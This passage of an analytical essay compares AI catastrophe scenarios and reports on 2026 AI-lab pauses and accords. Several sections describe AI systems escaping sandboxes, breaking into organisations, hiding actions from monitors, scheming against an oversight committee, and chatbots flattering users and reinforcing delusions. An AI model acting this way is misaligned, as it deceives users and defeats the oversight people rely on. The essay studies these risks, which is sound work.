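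In some of the most serious conversations, users said they were being followed, and the chatbot treated ordinary coincidences as proof. In others, users asked for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them and came back for the next message. Chatbots usually distorted beliefs by agreeing too readily with what users already thought, and less often by inventing facts.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. This gives some support to Davidson's story in which companies stop selling truthful AI because customers like flattery. A model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the more disempowering reply. Among conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose, particularly after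 May 2025. But different people may have started leaving ratings, and Sharma and his co-authors don't know what caused the rise.

The study supports the claim that some people willingly let AI think for them. It doesn't measure whether institutions still need people, which is what Kulveit's argument depends on. By its definition, a worker who loses her job to AI isn't disempowered if she understands what happened and acts on her own values, but a government minister who believes a chatbot's conspiracy theory is disempowered. The study also looks at single conversations with one company's product, so it can't show whether people recover their judgment later.

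### The economy in 2026

If the economy were starting to need people less, labour's share of income would probably fall and companies would probably use more AI. Both have happened. But labour's share is a poor indicator so far, because although it reached a record low in the United States this year, most of the fall came before AI could have caused it. A much faster fall from now on would be harder to explain without AI.

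Companies' use of AI is a more direct measure. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

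That gap matters for Critch's story, in which companies automate because those that don't soon lose money. If most companies see no effect on profits, this pressure may still be weak. But the survey figures could also fit a second explanation, that managers are adopting AI because they fear falling behind later, in which case competition would be affecting their decisions before it affected their profits.

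None of these figures shows whether companies could stop using AI if they wanted to, which is one reason Kulveit and his co-authors want better measures of human influence. A company that uses AI to draft decisions that its staff can overrule counts as an AI user, and so does a company that could no longer operate without AI.

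## Would people notice and push back?

In stories of gradual decline, people keep handing work to AI even though they lose influence by doing so. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, challenged this assumption in August 2026 in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He focuses on Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe and the gradual disempowerment argument of Kulveit and his colleagues, and thinks they all underestimate how people would respond.

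Jedlička's main complaint is that both accounts include only *positive feedback*, which strengthens a change, as when AI companies spend their profits on lobbying that raises those profits further. They leave out *negative feedback*, which counteracts a change, as when layoffs make voters angry enough to elect a government that restricts automation. He says they also treat people as "relatively static onlookers" and assume that AI spreads in much the same way all over the world.

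He overstates the point about feedback. Kulveit and his co-authors consider whether the economy, culture and the state could keep one another in check, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries. But he is right that they write little about unions, parties or protest movements that might form in response to AI and change what happens next.

### How resistance could change the course

Jedlička's starting point is that people will respond to what they think AI is doing, whether or not they are right. Similarly, if enough customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. When a company dismisses staff, the political response depends less on whether AI was the cause than on whether the public blames it. A forecast that AI will take control can also turn out to be wrong because people believe it and act to prevent it.

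Beliefs have more effect once people organise around them. Jedlička mentions the American screenwriters' union, which demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He thinks such movements could grow, because the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects a countermovement from people who work for AI companies and their suppliers, who would have a strong interest in defending the industry and plenty of money and political influence. He imagines a conflict between these "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

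Some early decisions are hard to reverse, which social scientists call *lock-in*. British railway companies fought over track width until Parliament settled it in the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States went from more than twenty incompatible widths to one largely because the Union won the Civil War. Decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models' weights, could be similarly hard to reverse. An early strike or election might therefore achieve more than a much larger protest ten years later. But lock-in could also protect a bad arrangement once hospitals and banks depend on it.

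Political systems differ too. Jedlička thinks the European Union, with its labour protections and stricter AI laws, may be better able to absorb job losses. The Chinese Communist Party could slow the spread of AI or control what people hear about it. He therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds, and thinks *AI 2027* may be more realistic here because it includes the rivalry between America and China.

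That rivalry also limits how much these differences can help, because a cautious country might have to copy the others or become unimportant, like the stricter countries in Critch's Production Web.

The last mechanism is *reactance*, an urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. AI systems that look after, advise or watch people might provoke it. They might also have the opposite effect, because people grow attached to machines that respond to them. Jedlička cites a study in which children bonded within days with robots that couldn't speak. There are therefore psychological reasons to expect both resistance and devotion, but they don't show which would be more common.

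Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which such responses become strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI. It could come before AI surpasses human abilities, because people would be reacting to what they expect.

### What the machine-breakers achieved

Jedlička's clearest examples of resistance come from England. In 1811 and 1812 textile workers called Luddites broke machines that threatened their trade, and in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He infers that people are unlikely to slide into powerlessness without at least trying to revolt.

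The examples show that people notice when machines threaten their livelihoods and can organise against them. They are much weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived, and he doesn't claim that either revolt redirected the technology, which is his test for a social singularity. In 1812 Parliament made breaking textile machinery punishable by death, so the state could suppress resistance without automated police.

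The workers of that period also had an advantage that future protesters might lack. Industrial Britain still needed people in its factories and army, and later generations could use this to win better pay and the vote. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that AI could remove this kind of leverage.

Jedlička offers his historical comparisons as aids to thought, not predictions. He accepts that people might put up with AI for years before unrest suddenly breaks out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. A very capable AI might also foresee unrest or even cause it. He warns that societies' escapes from earlier technological traps don't guarantee they will escape this one.

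He also borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. But Critch's stories suggest that a company that refuses to walk through may lose its customers to one that does.

### Could AI weaken the resistance?

Kulveit and his co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might not manage to notice what was happening and stop it, because companies that gain by replacing people would use their growing wealth to influence the government and public that people were counting on for protection.

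Suppose a million clerks each pay their union $200 a year, giving it an income of $200 million. AI then replaces half of them, and the union's income falls to $100 million. If employers save $40,000 a year on each clerk they replace, they save $20 billion a year, and 1% of that would match the union's original budget. The numbers are invented, but they show how automation could weaken a movement just as its members' grievances grow. The clerks who lost their jobs could still vote, though, and would have more time to campaign.

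Some people would defend AI without being paid to. Kulveit and his co-authors note that some are already trying to reduce the stigma against romantic relationships with AI because they want such relationships themselves. They resemble Jedlička's loyalists, except that their attachment is personal.

If politics failed, people could still threaten to revolt, but automated security forces, which Kulveit and his co-authors fear, would weaken that last resort too.

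This reply is most convincing once AI has made companies very rich and governments have automated their police. Until then, a government needs human soldiers and taxpayers, which gives people who see the danger coming some leverage to resist. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit shows whether resistance or automation would come first.

Kulveit and his co-authors also say that the links between the economy, culture and the state don't inherently favour human values. If so, they don't inherently favour companies either. A company can use a government to ignore voters, but voters can also use it to restrain the company. Kulveit and his co-authors explain why companies would usually win by separately claiming that nearly everyone has an incentive to use more AI.

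Somebody also has to give the automated police their orders. If officials use the police to stay in office, most people lose power but the officials keep it. That outcome is closer to Davidson's concentration of power than to a world in which everyone loses control.

### Restraint at the AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the leading AI companies held back several times, which allows a partial test of whether competition makes restraint impossible.

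| What the company did | How long it lasted | What happened at a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model | February to June | Rivals probably closed much of the gap, by Anthropic's account |
| OpenAI paused training aimed at deployment | Two weeks, announced in August | Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
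| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on superintelligence |

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what Critch's account of competition would predict, because the company now promised to stop only when stopping wouldn't put it behind.

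Yet Anthropic began holding back Mythos in the same month. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post otherwise sceptical of Anthropic. The company therefore weakened its promise and then gave up more than the new promise seemed to require, though the size of the loss is Amodei's own estimate.

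In July an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" urged people to prepare for a possible slowdown. It didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, so it didn't test whether any company would accept a loss. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, which describes the debate that followed, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says many people became far more alarmed after the attack on Hugging Face, when they learned that OpenAI had been training models for months while the models shared an unofficial message board.

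OpenAI's August pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), came after that incident. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, announced its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation to a caution flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. But he noted that the companies had no formal agreement, so any of them could speed up again at any time.

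On 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. His reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) were the Hugging Face incident and the speed with which AI had begun to improve AI. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also said that commercial competition makes the dangers worse.

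Amodei used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make their models safe, not halting training. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals did. But the companies would have to coordinate to set common limits on the speed of progress, and he thought some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's help.

The four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). But three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

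OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research had discovered a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified this.

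The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI attributed the end of the pause to these repairs. Anthropic released a new model two days into the pause, but there is no evidence that this hurried OpenAI.

Shelving a product may cost more than a short break in training. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.

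### An agreement without penalties

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as one page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to hire outside auditors and have an independent committee of its board review the auditors' reports.

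The accord partly solves the problem of going first, because the signatories accept the same burdens together. But they committed to controls and audits, not to a slower pace. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the accord has no formal means of enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding", and its controls don't appear to cover the wider industry.

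The same law firm mentions that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors. Any joint restraint raises a related problem, because an agreement that stops rivals from racing can also protect them from competition.

The companies and the government met on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to hold their board reviews by then.

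### Two readings of the same year

The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that leaders' choices still matter. Anthropic and OpenAI each held back more than once, publicly explained why, and remained among the leading developers. This also resembles Jedlička's negative feedback, because a dangerous incident alarmed people and companies became more cautious. Amodei's fear of what a more capable group of agents might do within a year is the kind of anticipation Jedlička describes.

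Amodei defends this reading in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that developers and governments can change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. He also thinks competition can spread caution, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it.

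His evidence for that mechanism is mostly his experience of hiring. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei concedes that a company leading the race to the top also speeds up the whole field.

On the other reading, the companies held back only for as long as they could without falling far behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That also means a company can delay for six weeks and stay close to the front. Holding back Mythos for four months was closer to a real test, and by Amodei's account it used up much of Anthropic's lead.

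A much longer pause might have a different result. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind its competitors without achieving its safety aims. Nothing in 2026 confirms this, because no company stopped for long enough. Anthropic does seem to expect something similar. As Tech Trenches points out, it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

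Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks the pauses so far are far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and that America's lead over China is far shorter than that. Even a three-year slowdown would be 26 times as long as Anthropic's six weeks. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

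Outsiders also have trouble checking what a company has given up. The blog Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But a rival that can't see a pause has less reason to match it.

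The stock market's reaction fits either reading. Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks when Amodei announced the delay, and its shares rose about 7% that morning. Investors may not mind a delay, in which case the pressure to race may be weaker than in the Production Web story, or they may have thought six weeks was too short to matter. The rise is weak evidence for both explanations because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway.

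Amodei combines the two readings. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks developers' choices can greatly reduce the danger, but that voluntary measures aren't enough and only a law would make every company comply. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded to Amodei's November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people.

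All of this is better evidence about sudden dangers than gradual ones. The companies were responding to AI agents that broke into other people's computers, which gave the public a date, a victim and a company to blame. A slow loss of influence might never produce such an event. The companies also kept selling AI while they held back on training. Anthropic released two more models on 9 November, during its delay, and none of the pauses limited how many workers customers could replace with AI. Jedlička expects much of the resistance to come from those workers, but in 2026 it was mostly the companies' own leaders who decided to hold back.

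## What does each kind of story show, and what does it hide?

A writer could attribute the pauses of 2026 to careful leaders, or describe companies that stop only for as long as their rivals let them. The events would be the same, but readers would watch for different warnings and blame different people. *AI 2027* and Critch's Production Web differ in the same way.

| | *AI 2027* | The Production Web |
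|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The US President, OpenBrain's leaders, the Oversight Committee, China's leaders and a few AI systems | Unnamed companies, boards, banks, regulators and governments |
| Who has little effect on the ending | Workers, voters, users and most countries | The same groups, and also any single company or official |
| Warning signs | Odd test results that a safety team finds within a month | Boards can't tell whom their companies serve, and auditors lose track of the money |
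| When it is too late | Probably after December 2027, if the committee continues | Before people are sure there is a problem |
| Who is responsible | Agent-4, the members who vote to continue and the executives who persuade them | Nobody primarily |
| What people can check | Dated predictions | The order of events, and the claim that companies which hold out lose business |

A reader of *AI 2027* learns to look for specific events within a period of months, but might relax if no memo leaks and no committee meets. In the ending where the committee continues, people laugh at the researchers who predicted disaster, and the public trusts the AI more with each quiet week. Cheap goods have a similar effect in the Production Web. Both stories include a prosperous period after it is too late to prevent disaster, so prosperity is weak evidence against either.

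### Telling the committee's vote as a process

Any ten people on the Oversight Committee would face the same close rival, the same dependence on Agent-4 and the same inconclusive evidence.

Suppose ten different people vote, each deciding independently. If the pressures leave each of them equally likely to vote either way, the chance of at least six votes to continue is about 38%, the chance of at least six to slow down is the same, and the chance of a tie is 25%, so the choice of members matters a great deal. If the pressures make each member 90% likely to vote to continue, the chance of at least six such votes is 99.8%, and replacing the members would almost never change the result. A 6–4 vote looks much more like the first case. By making the vote so close, Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that competition hasn't already determined the outcome.

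But competition also affects who advises the leaders. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department starts to require security clearances in May 2027. Some AI safety sympathisers lose their influence or their jobs because of fears that they might become whistleblowers. By October, the staff who brief the committee are less likely to favour stopping.

The months after a vote to slow down also look more like a process than a leader's choice. In December, diplomats consider a war, a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither America nor China wants to appear weak or trusts the available technology to prove the other is honest, so they do nothing. Two months later, the President consults the committee and chooses to race.

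The committee's vote still changes the ending, because by then OpenBrain's researchers have used a more transparent system to develop an aligned successor. The race continues with that successor in place of the earlier AI system.

A separate experiment would change the incentive. If DeepCent were two years behind, the main argument for keeping Agent-4 in use would disappear, and the same ten members would probably vote to investigate. In Steven Veld's version, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), American rivals are closer, which strengthens the incentive. But the President makes the decision instead of the committee, so the comparison can't isolate the incentive's effect.

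Closer rivals also have mixed effects in Veld's story, so "more competition" is too vague a description of what changed. They rush products to market but give the President a second advanced model. The two trailing companies eventually merge, partly because OpenBrain's safety practices worry them.

### Telling the Production Web as decisions

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch rarely says who approved anything. Software spreads through companies, banks struggle to keep up, and countries loosen their rules. But most of these steps need somebody's consent. Critch gives some of the drawbacks of refusing, and the others in this table are reasonable guesses.

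| Who could have refused | What they could have refused to do | What refusal would have cost them |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers | Publish the algorithm | Credit for the discovery |
| The first boards | Let software manage staff without a human veto | Some profit at first, and customers later |
| The maker of the engineering assistant | Let it upgrade the management software | A profitable product, and its lead if a rival went ahead |
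| Banks | Serve companies whose payments no person could follow | Those companies' business |
| Courts and lawmakers | Judge competition cases mainly by the benefit to consumers | Long legal fights, and perhaps higher prices for voters |
| The first government to loosen its rules | Compete for the companies in this way | An economic boom |
| Governments that people ask for a shutdown | Let the companies carry on | A civil war |

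Refusing becomes harder as the story goes on. In the first year, one board could keep its human managers and lose a little profit, but that would achieve almost nothing if its rivals replaced theirs. By the end, a shutdown might save everyone, but only if governments won a civil war first.

The first government to loosen its rules may be the best place to look for a decision that mattered. It does so to get richer, while other countries are still strict and so aren't drawing its companies away. It might fear that another country would otherwise go first, but none has yet. Once it loosens its rules, the stricter countries have to follow or lose importance, so the competitive pressure that Critch describes applies much more strongly to them.

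The boards also know more than one might expect in an agentless story. Critch calls their members "concerned and overwhelmed" before the public is certain that anything is wrong. A board that closed its company would lose its customers to competitors. But a board could warn the public or ask the government to restrain the whole industry, which would hurt the company far less. Critch doesn't mention any board trying to do either.

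### Change the person, then the incentive

Both retellings use the same two-step test. The first step is to replace the decision-maker with someone else who could plausibly have had the job, while keeping the incentives the same. The second is to keep the original decision-maker and change the incentives. The story is about a decision if only the first change alters the ending, and about a process if only the second does. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test changes one agent's behaviour, so it covers only the first step.

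| Turning point | Someone else in the same job | The same person with a different incentive |
|---|---|---|
| The committee's vote | Could change the ending, because the vote is close | Would probably change it if DeepCent were far behind |
| The first company to automate its management | Would change little, because a competitor would do it | Could change the ending if customers or the law penalised every company that did it |
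| The first government to loosen its rules | Could delay the ending until another government did the same | Could change the ending if a treaty removed the reward |
| Petrov's report of a false alarm in 1983 | Could have brought war closer | More time to respond would have made a mistake less likely |

Changing the incentive makes a difference in every row, partly because a large enough reward or penalty would change almost any decision. A fair test would compare changes that are about equally hard to make. A board can replace a chief executive in an afternoon, whereas a treaty between America and China might take years, so replacing the leader may be the better choice even if the incentive matters more.

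We can just as easily imagine a replacement who would never get the job. A chief executive who didn't care about profit might use AI very differently, but investors probably wouldn't appoint her, and would quickly dismiss her if they did.

The test also can't show more than the writer has assumed. Critch assumes that a competitor is always ready to take the next step, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume a divided committee. To learn which assumption is more realistic, researchers would need cases in which a leader was replaced while the competition stayed the same, such as after the sudden death of a chief executive.

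### The problem of many hands

In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of assigning blame in such cases "the problem of many hands". So many people contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson preferred to judge people individually, by asking whether they helped to cause the result and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected two common alternatives. He objected to blaming whoever is in charge because that person may have had little to do with the decision, and to blaming the whole group because that treats people who pushed for a decision like those who fought it.

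By that standard, people in the Production Web share the blame very unequally, even though nobody is primarily responsible. A director who automates her company early on contributes a little and can't foresee the outcome. An official who loosens the rules to attract business contributes more, is under less pressure, and can see that other countries will have to respond. A customer who buys the cheap goods contributes almost nothing.

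Thompson also discussed the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. If that is true, refusing wouldn't have prevented the outcome, but the person still took part in it. The excuse therefore matters more to someone trying to prevent a catastrophe than to someone judging the people who caused it.

Decision-centred stories have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one of the six committee members who vote to continue changes sides, the committee is tied at 5–5. A majority for slowing down requires two of them to change sides, so none of the six could have produced it alone. A rule that blamed only people whose own vote was decisive would excuse all six.

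### Excuses and missing people

Powerful people can use an agentless story as an excuse. After the memo about Agent-4 leaks in *AI 2027*, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that an arms race is under way, that human-level AI is inevitable and that America has to be first. In the ending where the committee keeps using Agent-4, blaming "the race" would be partly right, but it would leave out China's offer of a pause and the President's refusal.

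Critch thinks the preferences of companies and AI systems need attention as well as the competition between them, so he isn't excusing anyone. But in the slow versions of his story, he says that workers get generous retirement packages but not who gets the profits. Readers therefore can't tell whether the people who gained the most could have stopped the catastrophe.

*AI 2027* names many powerful people but gives everyone else little influence. OpenBrain has promised to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment, so the British learn nothing about the systems it uses internally. After the leak, European leaders demand a pause, with support from India, Israel, Russia and China, but they don't get one.

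Voters do little better in the slowdown ending. Most of them want AI development to stop, but every candidate in the 2028 presidential election promises some mixture of beating China and staying safe. People in the Middle East, Africa and South America watch their regions lose importance.

OpenBrain's employees have more influence, and their protests stop the White House from replacing the chief executive. Later, the committee gives both main parties equal access to its best AI adviser, partly because of an implicit threat that somebody would expose anything less fair.

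Kokotajlo and his co-authors could defend the public's small role as part of their forecast. In their scenario, only OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, one of its teams, a few dozen officials and some Chinese spies know everything Agent-2 can do in January 2027. The public can't object to the system because it hasn't heard of it. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months in 2026, which makes a period of restricted access plausible, though outsiders knew about the model before its release.

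The same defence doesn't work for the years after Agent-5's release, when millions of people use the AI and lose their jobs to it. In the scenario, they are content because Agent-5 manages the change so well. That is a strong assumption about workers, and Jedlička's objection to stories of gradual decline also applies to it.

### How the dated predictions have done

People can check parts of *AI 2027* against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

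| Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by the middle of the year | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI's reached about $20 billion |
| AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October |
| AI agents work as personal assistants but struggle to attract wide use | Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this correct |
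| The leader's American rivals are 3–9 months behind | They were 0–2 months behind |

The 65% figure depends on how one combines the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged the results within categories such as computing power and revenue, which gave an overall pace of 58% to 66%. Treating the 15 predictions separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They trusted those figures less because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

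Some individual grades are uncertain too. METR measures the length of coding task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. That length grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical forecast from the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace in the graph readers originally saw, which contained an error. On SWE-bench Verified, AI made less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI later audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that reject correct solutions, so flaws in the benchmark may explain part of the shortfall.

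If progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the move from fully automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening within 2027. AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which shifts the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario's leading company reaches annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion in 2026. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had topped $65 billion. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. As in 2025, actual revenue was ahead of the scenario, but on these figures valuations were behind it.

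The grade for the gap between companies matters most here, because the narrower the gap, the sooner a rival can take a step that one company refuses. The scenario therefore made a single company's decision look more important than it would have been in early 2026. A commenter on the grades doubted that any company was clearly in the lead, because each was ahead in different areas.

The grades cover things like computing power, revenue and test scores, and none of them tests the committee's vote. These measures could look the same up to October 2027 even if competition had made the vote a formality. Accurate predictions about them would show that the forecasters understand the technology, but would be much weaker evidence that ten people's choice decides what follows.

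Kokotajlo has also predicted some events correctly but got their dates wrong. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a scenario he wrote in 2021 had America restricting chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022. The scenario also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen.

Adding detail also makes a story less likely to be true. If a scenario requires ten independent events, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working through specific possibilities is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely.

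The same trade-off is a good defence of agentless stories. Critch's claim that competition gradually excludes people can be true whichever jobs companies automate first and whoever is President.

### What would count against an agentless story

A story without dates is harder to prove wrong. If people still run their companies in 2040, a believer can say the process needs more time. Even Critch's flash economy, which follows events day by day, starts from an invented product launch that could happen in any year.

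The mechanisms in these stories imply things researchers could check if they chose a period and a threshold in advance. The periods and thresholds given here are only suggestions.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Companies that keep human managers lose business | Ten years after good management software appears, such companies have kept their share of sales in most industries |
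| If one company refuses a step, another soon takes it | Rivals that could build a product one company has withheld repeatedly choose not to for years |
| Countries loosen strict rules to compete | Strict countries keep their rules without losing investment, or other countries copy them |
| People can't take control back once they depend on AI | Hospitals, banks and ministries regularly replace or switch off their AI systems and keep working |
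| Governments neglect citizens they no longer need | Governments that get most of their income from AI keep improving services and still leave office when they lose elections |

The fourth claim needs its own evidence, because automation alone doesn't show that people have lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the other steps. A survey that found AI in every bank would reveal little about whether the banks could manage without it, so a better test would be to ask a few of them to work for a week without their main AI supplier.

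Evidence against one claim wouldn't refute every agentless story. The Flash War, for example, doesn't depend on how well human-managed companies do. Some claims would also take longer to test than others. Sales figures could show within a few years whether companies with human managers were losing business. But by the time it became clear that governments had stopped serving citizens they didn't need, those citizens might already have lost the means to object.

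## Which interventions does each kind of story suggest?

If a catastrophe would depend on a few people's choice, it makes sense to help them choose well. But changing their incentives makes more sense if competition would push almost anyone in their position towards the same choice. Some researchers propose acting before anyone knows which kind of story is right.

### Helping a committee to choose well

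Better information helps most when the decision is still open. In *AI 2027*, the Oversight Committee has only inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. If each of its ten members independently had a 50% chance of voting to slow down, the chance of a majority for slowing down would be 38%. Evidence that raised each member's chance to 70% would raise the chance of a majority to about 85%. But if competition had left each member with only a 10% chance of voting to slow down, the same 20-point increase would raise the chance of a majority from almost zero to about 5%.

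Officials also can't weigh evidence they never see. In 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that included a 30-day review period. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes policy specialist Dave Kasten, who called this a "reasonable compromise" but thought the bigger question was how much the government would learn about what companies do internally. A review that covered only products ready for release would come too late in *AI 2027*, where Agent-4 designs its successor before the public has used either system.

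Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore includes giving the government and the public more visibility into automated AI research. Each recommendation is supposed to have little downside, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never automates research. The recommendations are also supposed to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage. Such a disadvantage would add to the pressure on the committee.

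The committee exists only because a whistleblower leaked the safety team's memo. Without the leak, OpenBrain's leaders could have rejected the team's request in private. Legal protection would make such disclosures more likely, and a safe way to warn officials might make leaks to newspapers unnecessary. Legal protection would have to cover employees with security clearances, and warnings about work that is dangerous but legal. It would also have to address financial pressure to stay silent, because many employees would agree not to criticise their company rather than lose their shares. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo was willing to lose $2 million in shares to avoid such a clause when he left OpenAI in 2024.

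Outside evaluators could give the committee stronger evidence. In the slowdown ending, the outside researchers who expose Agent-4 arrive only after the vote. If they had already been working at OpenBrain, the committee could have had their findings in October. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of arrangement in September 2026. The evaluators would need access to the system before anyone repaired it, because an evaluator who saw Agent-4 only after OpenBrain's quick fixes might wrongly reassure everyone.

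Adding members to the committee would change little if they were also executives and officials who stood to lose power by slowing down. Judges, legislators from both parties or representatives of allied countries would have less to lose and would make it harder for the committee to seize power later. But they would depend on the same briefings, and by November of the worse ending, Agent-5 controls what the committee sees.

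Alignment research inside the company would make it easier to stop using Agent-4. In October the committee's only alternative is the older Agent-3. If OpenBrain had spent the year building a capable model with readable reasoning, the committee could have switched to that model and slowed down less.

Companies may not allow much time for such research once the evidence is alarming. Qubit reports that Kokotajlo recently polled an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, by show of hands. He asked how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, or one month. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain takes about three months after the vote to develop an aligned successor, so one month wouldn't be enough. This crude survey suggests that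 most of the research would have to be finished before the branch point.

### Reducing the pressure to compete

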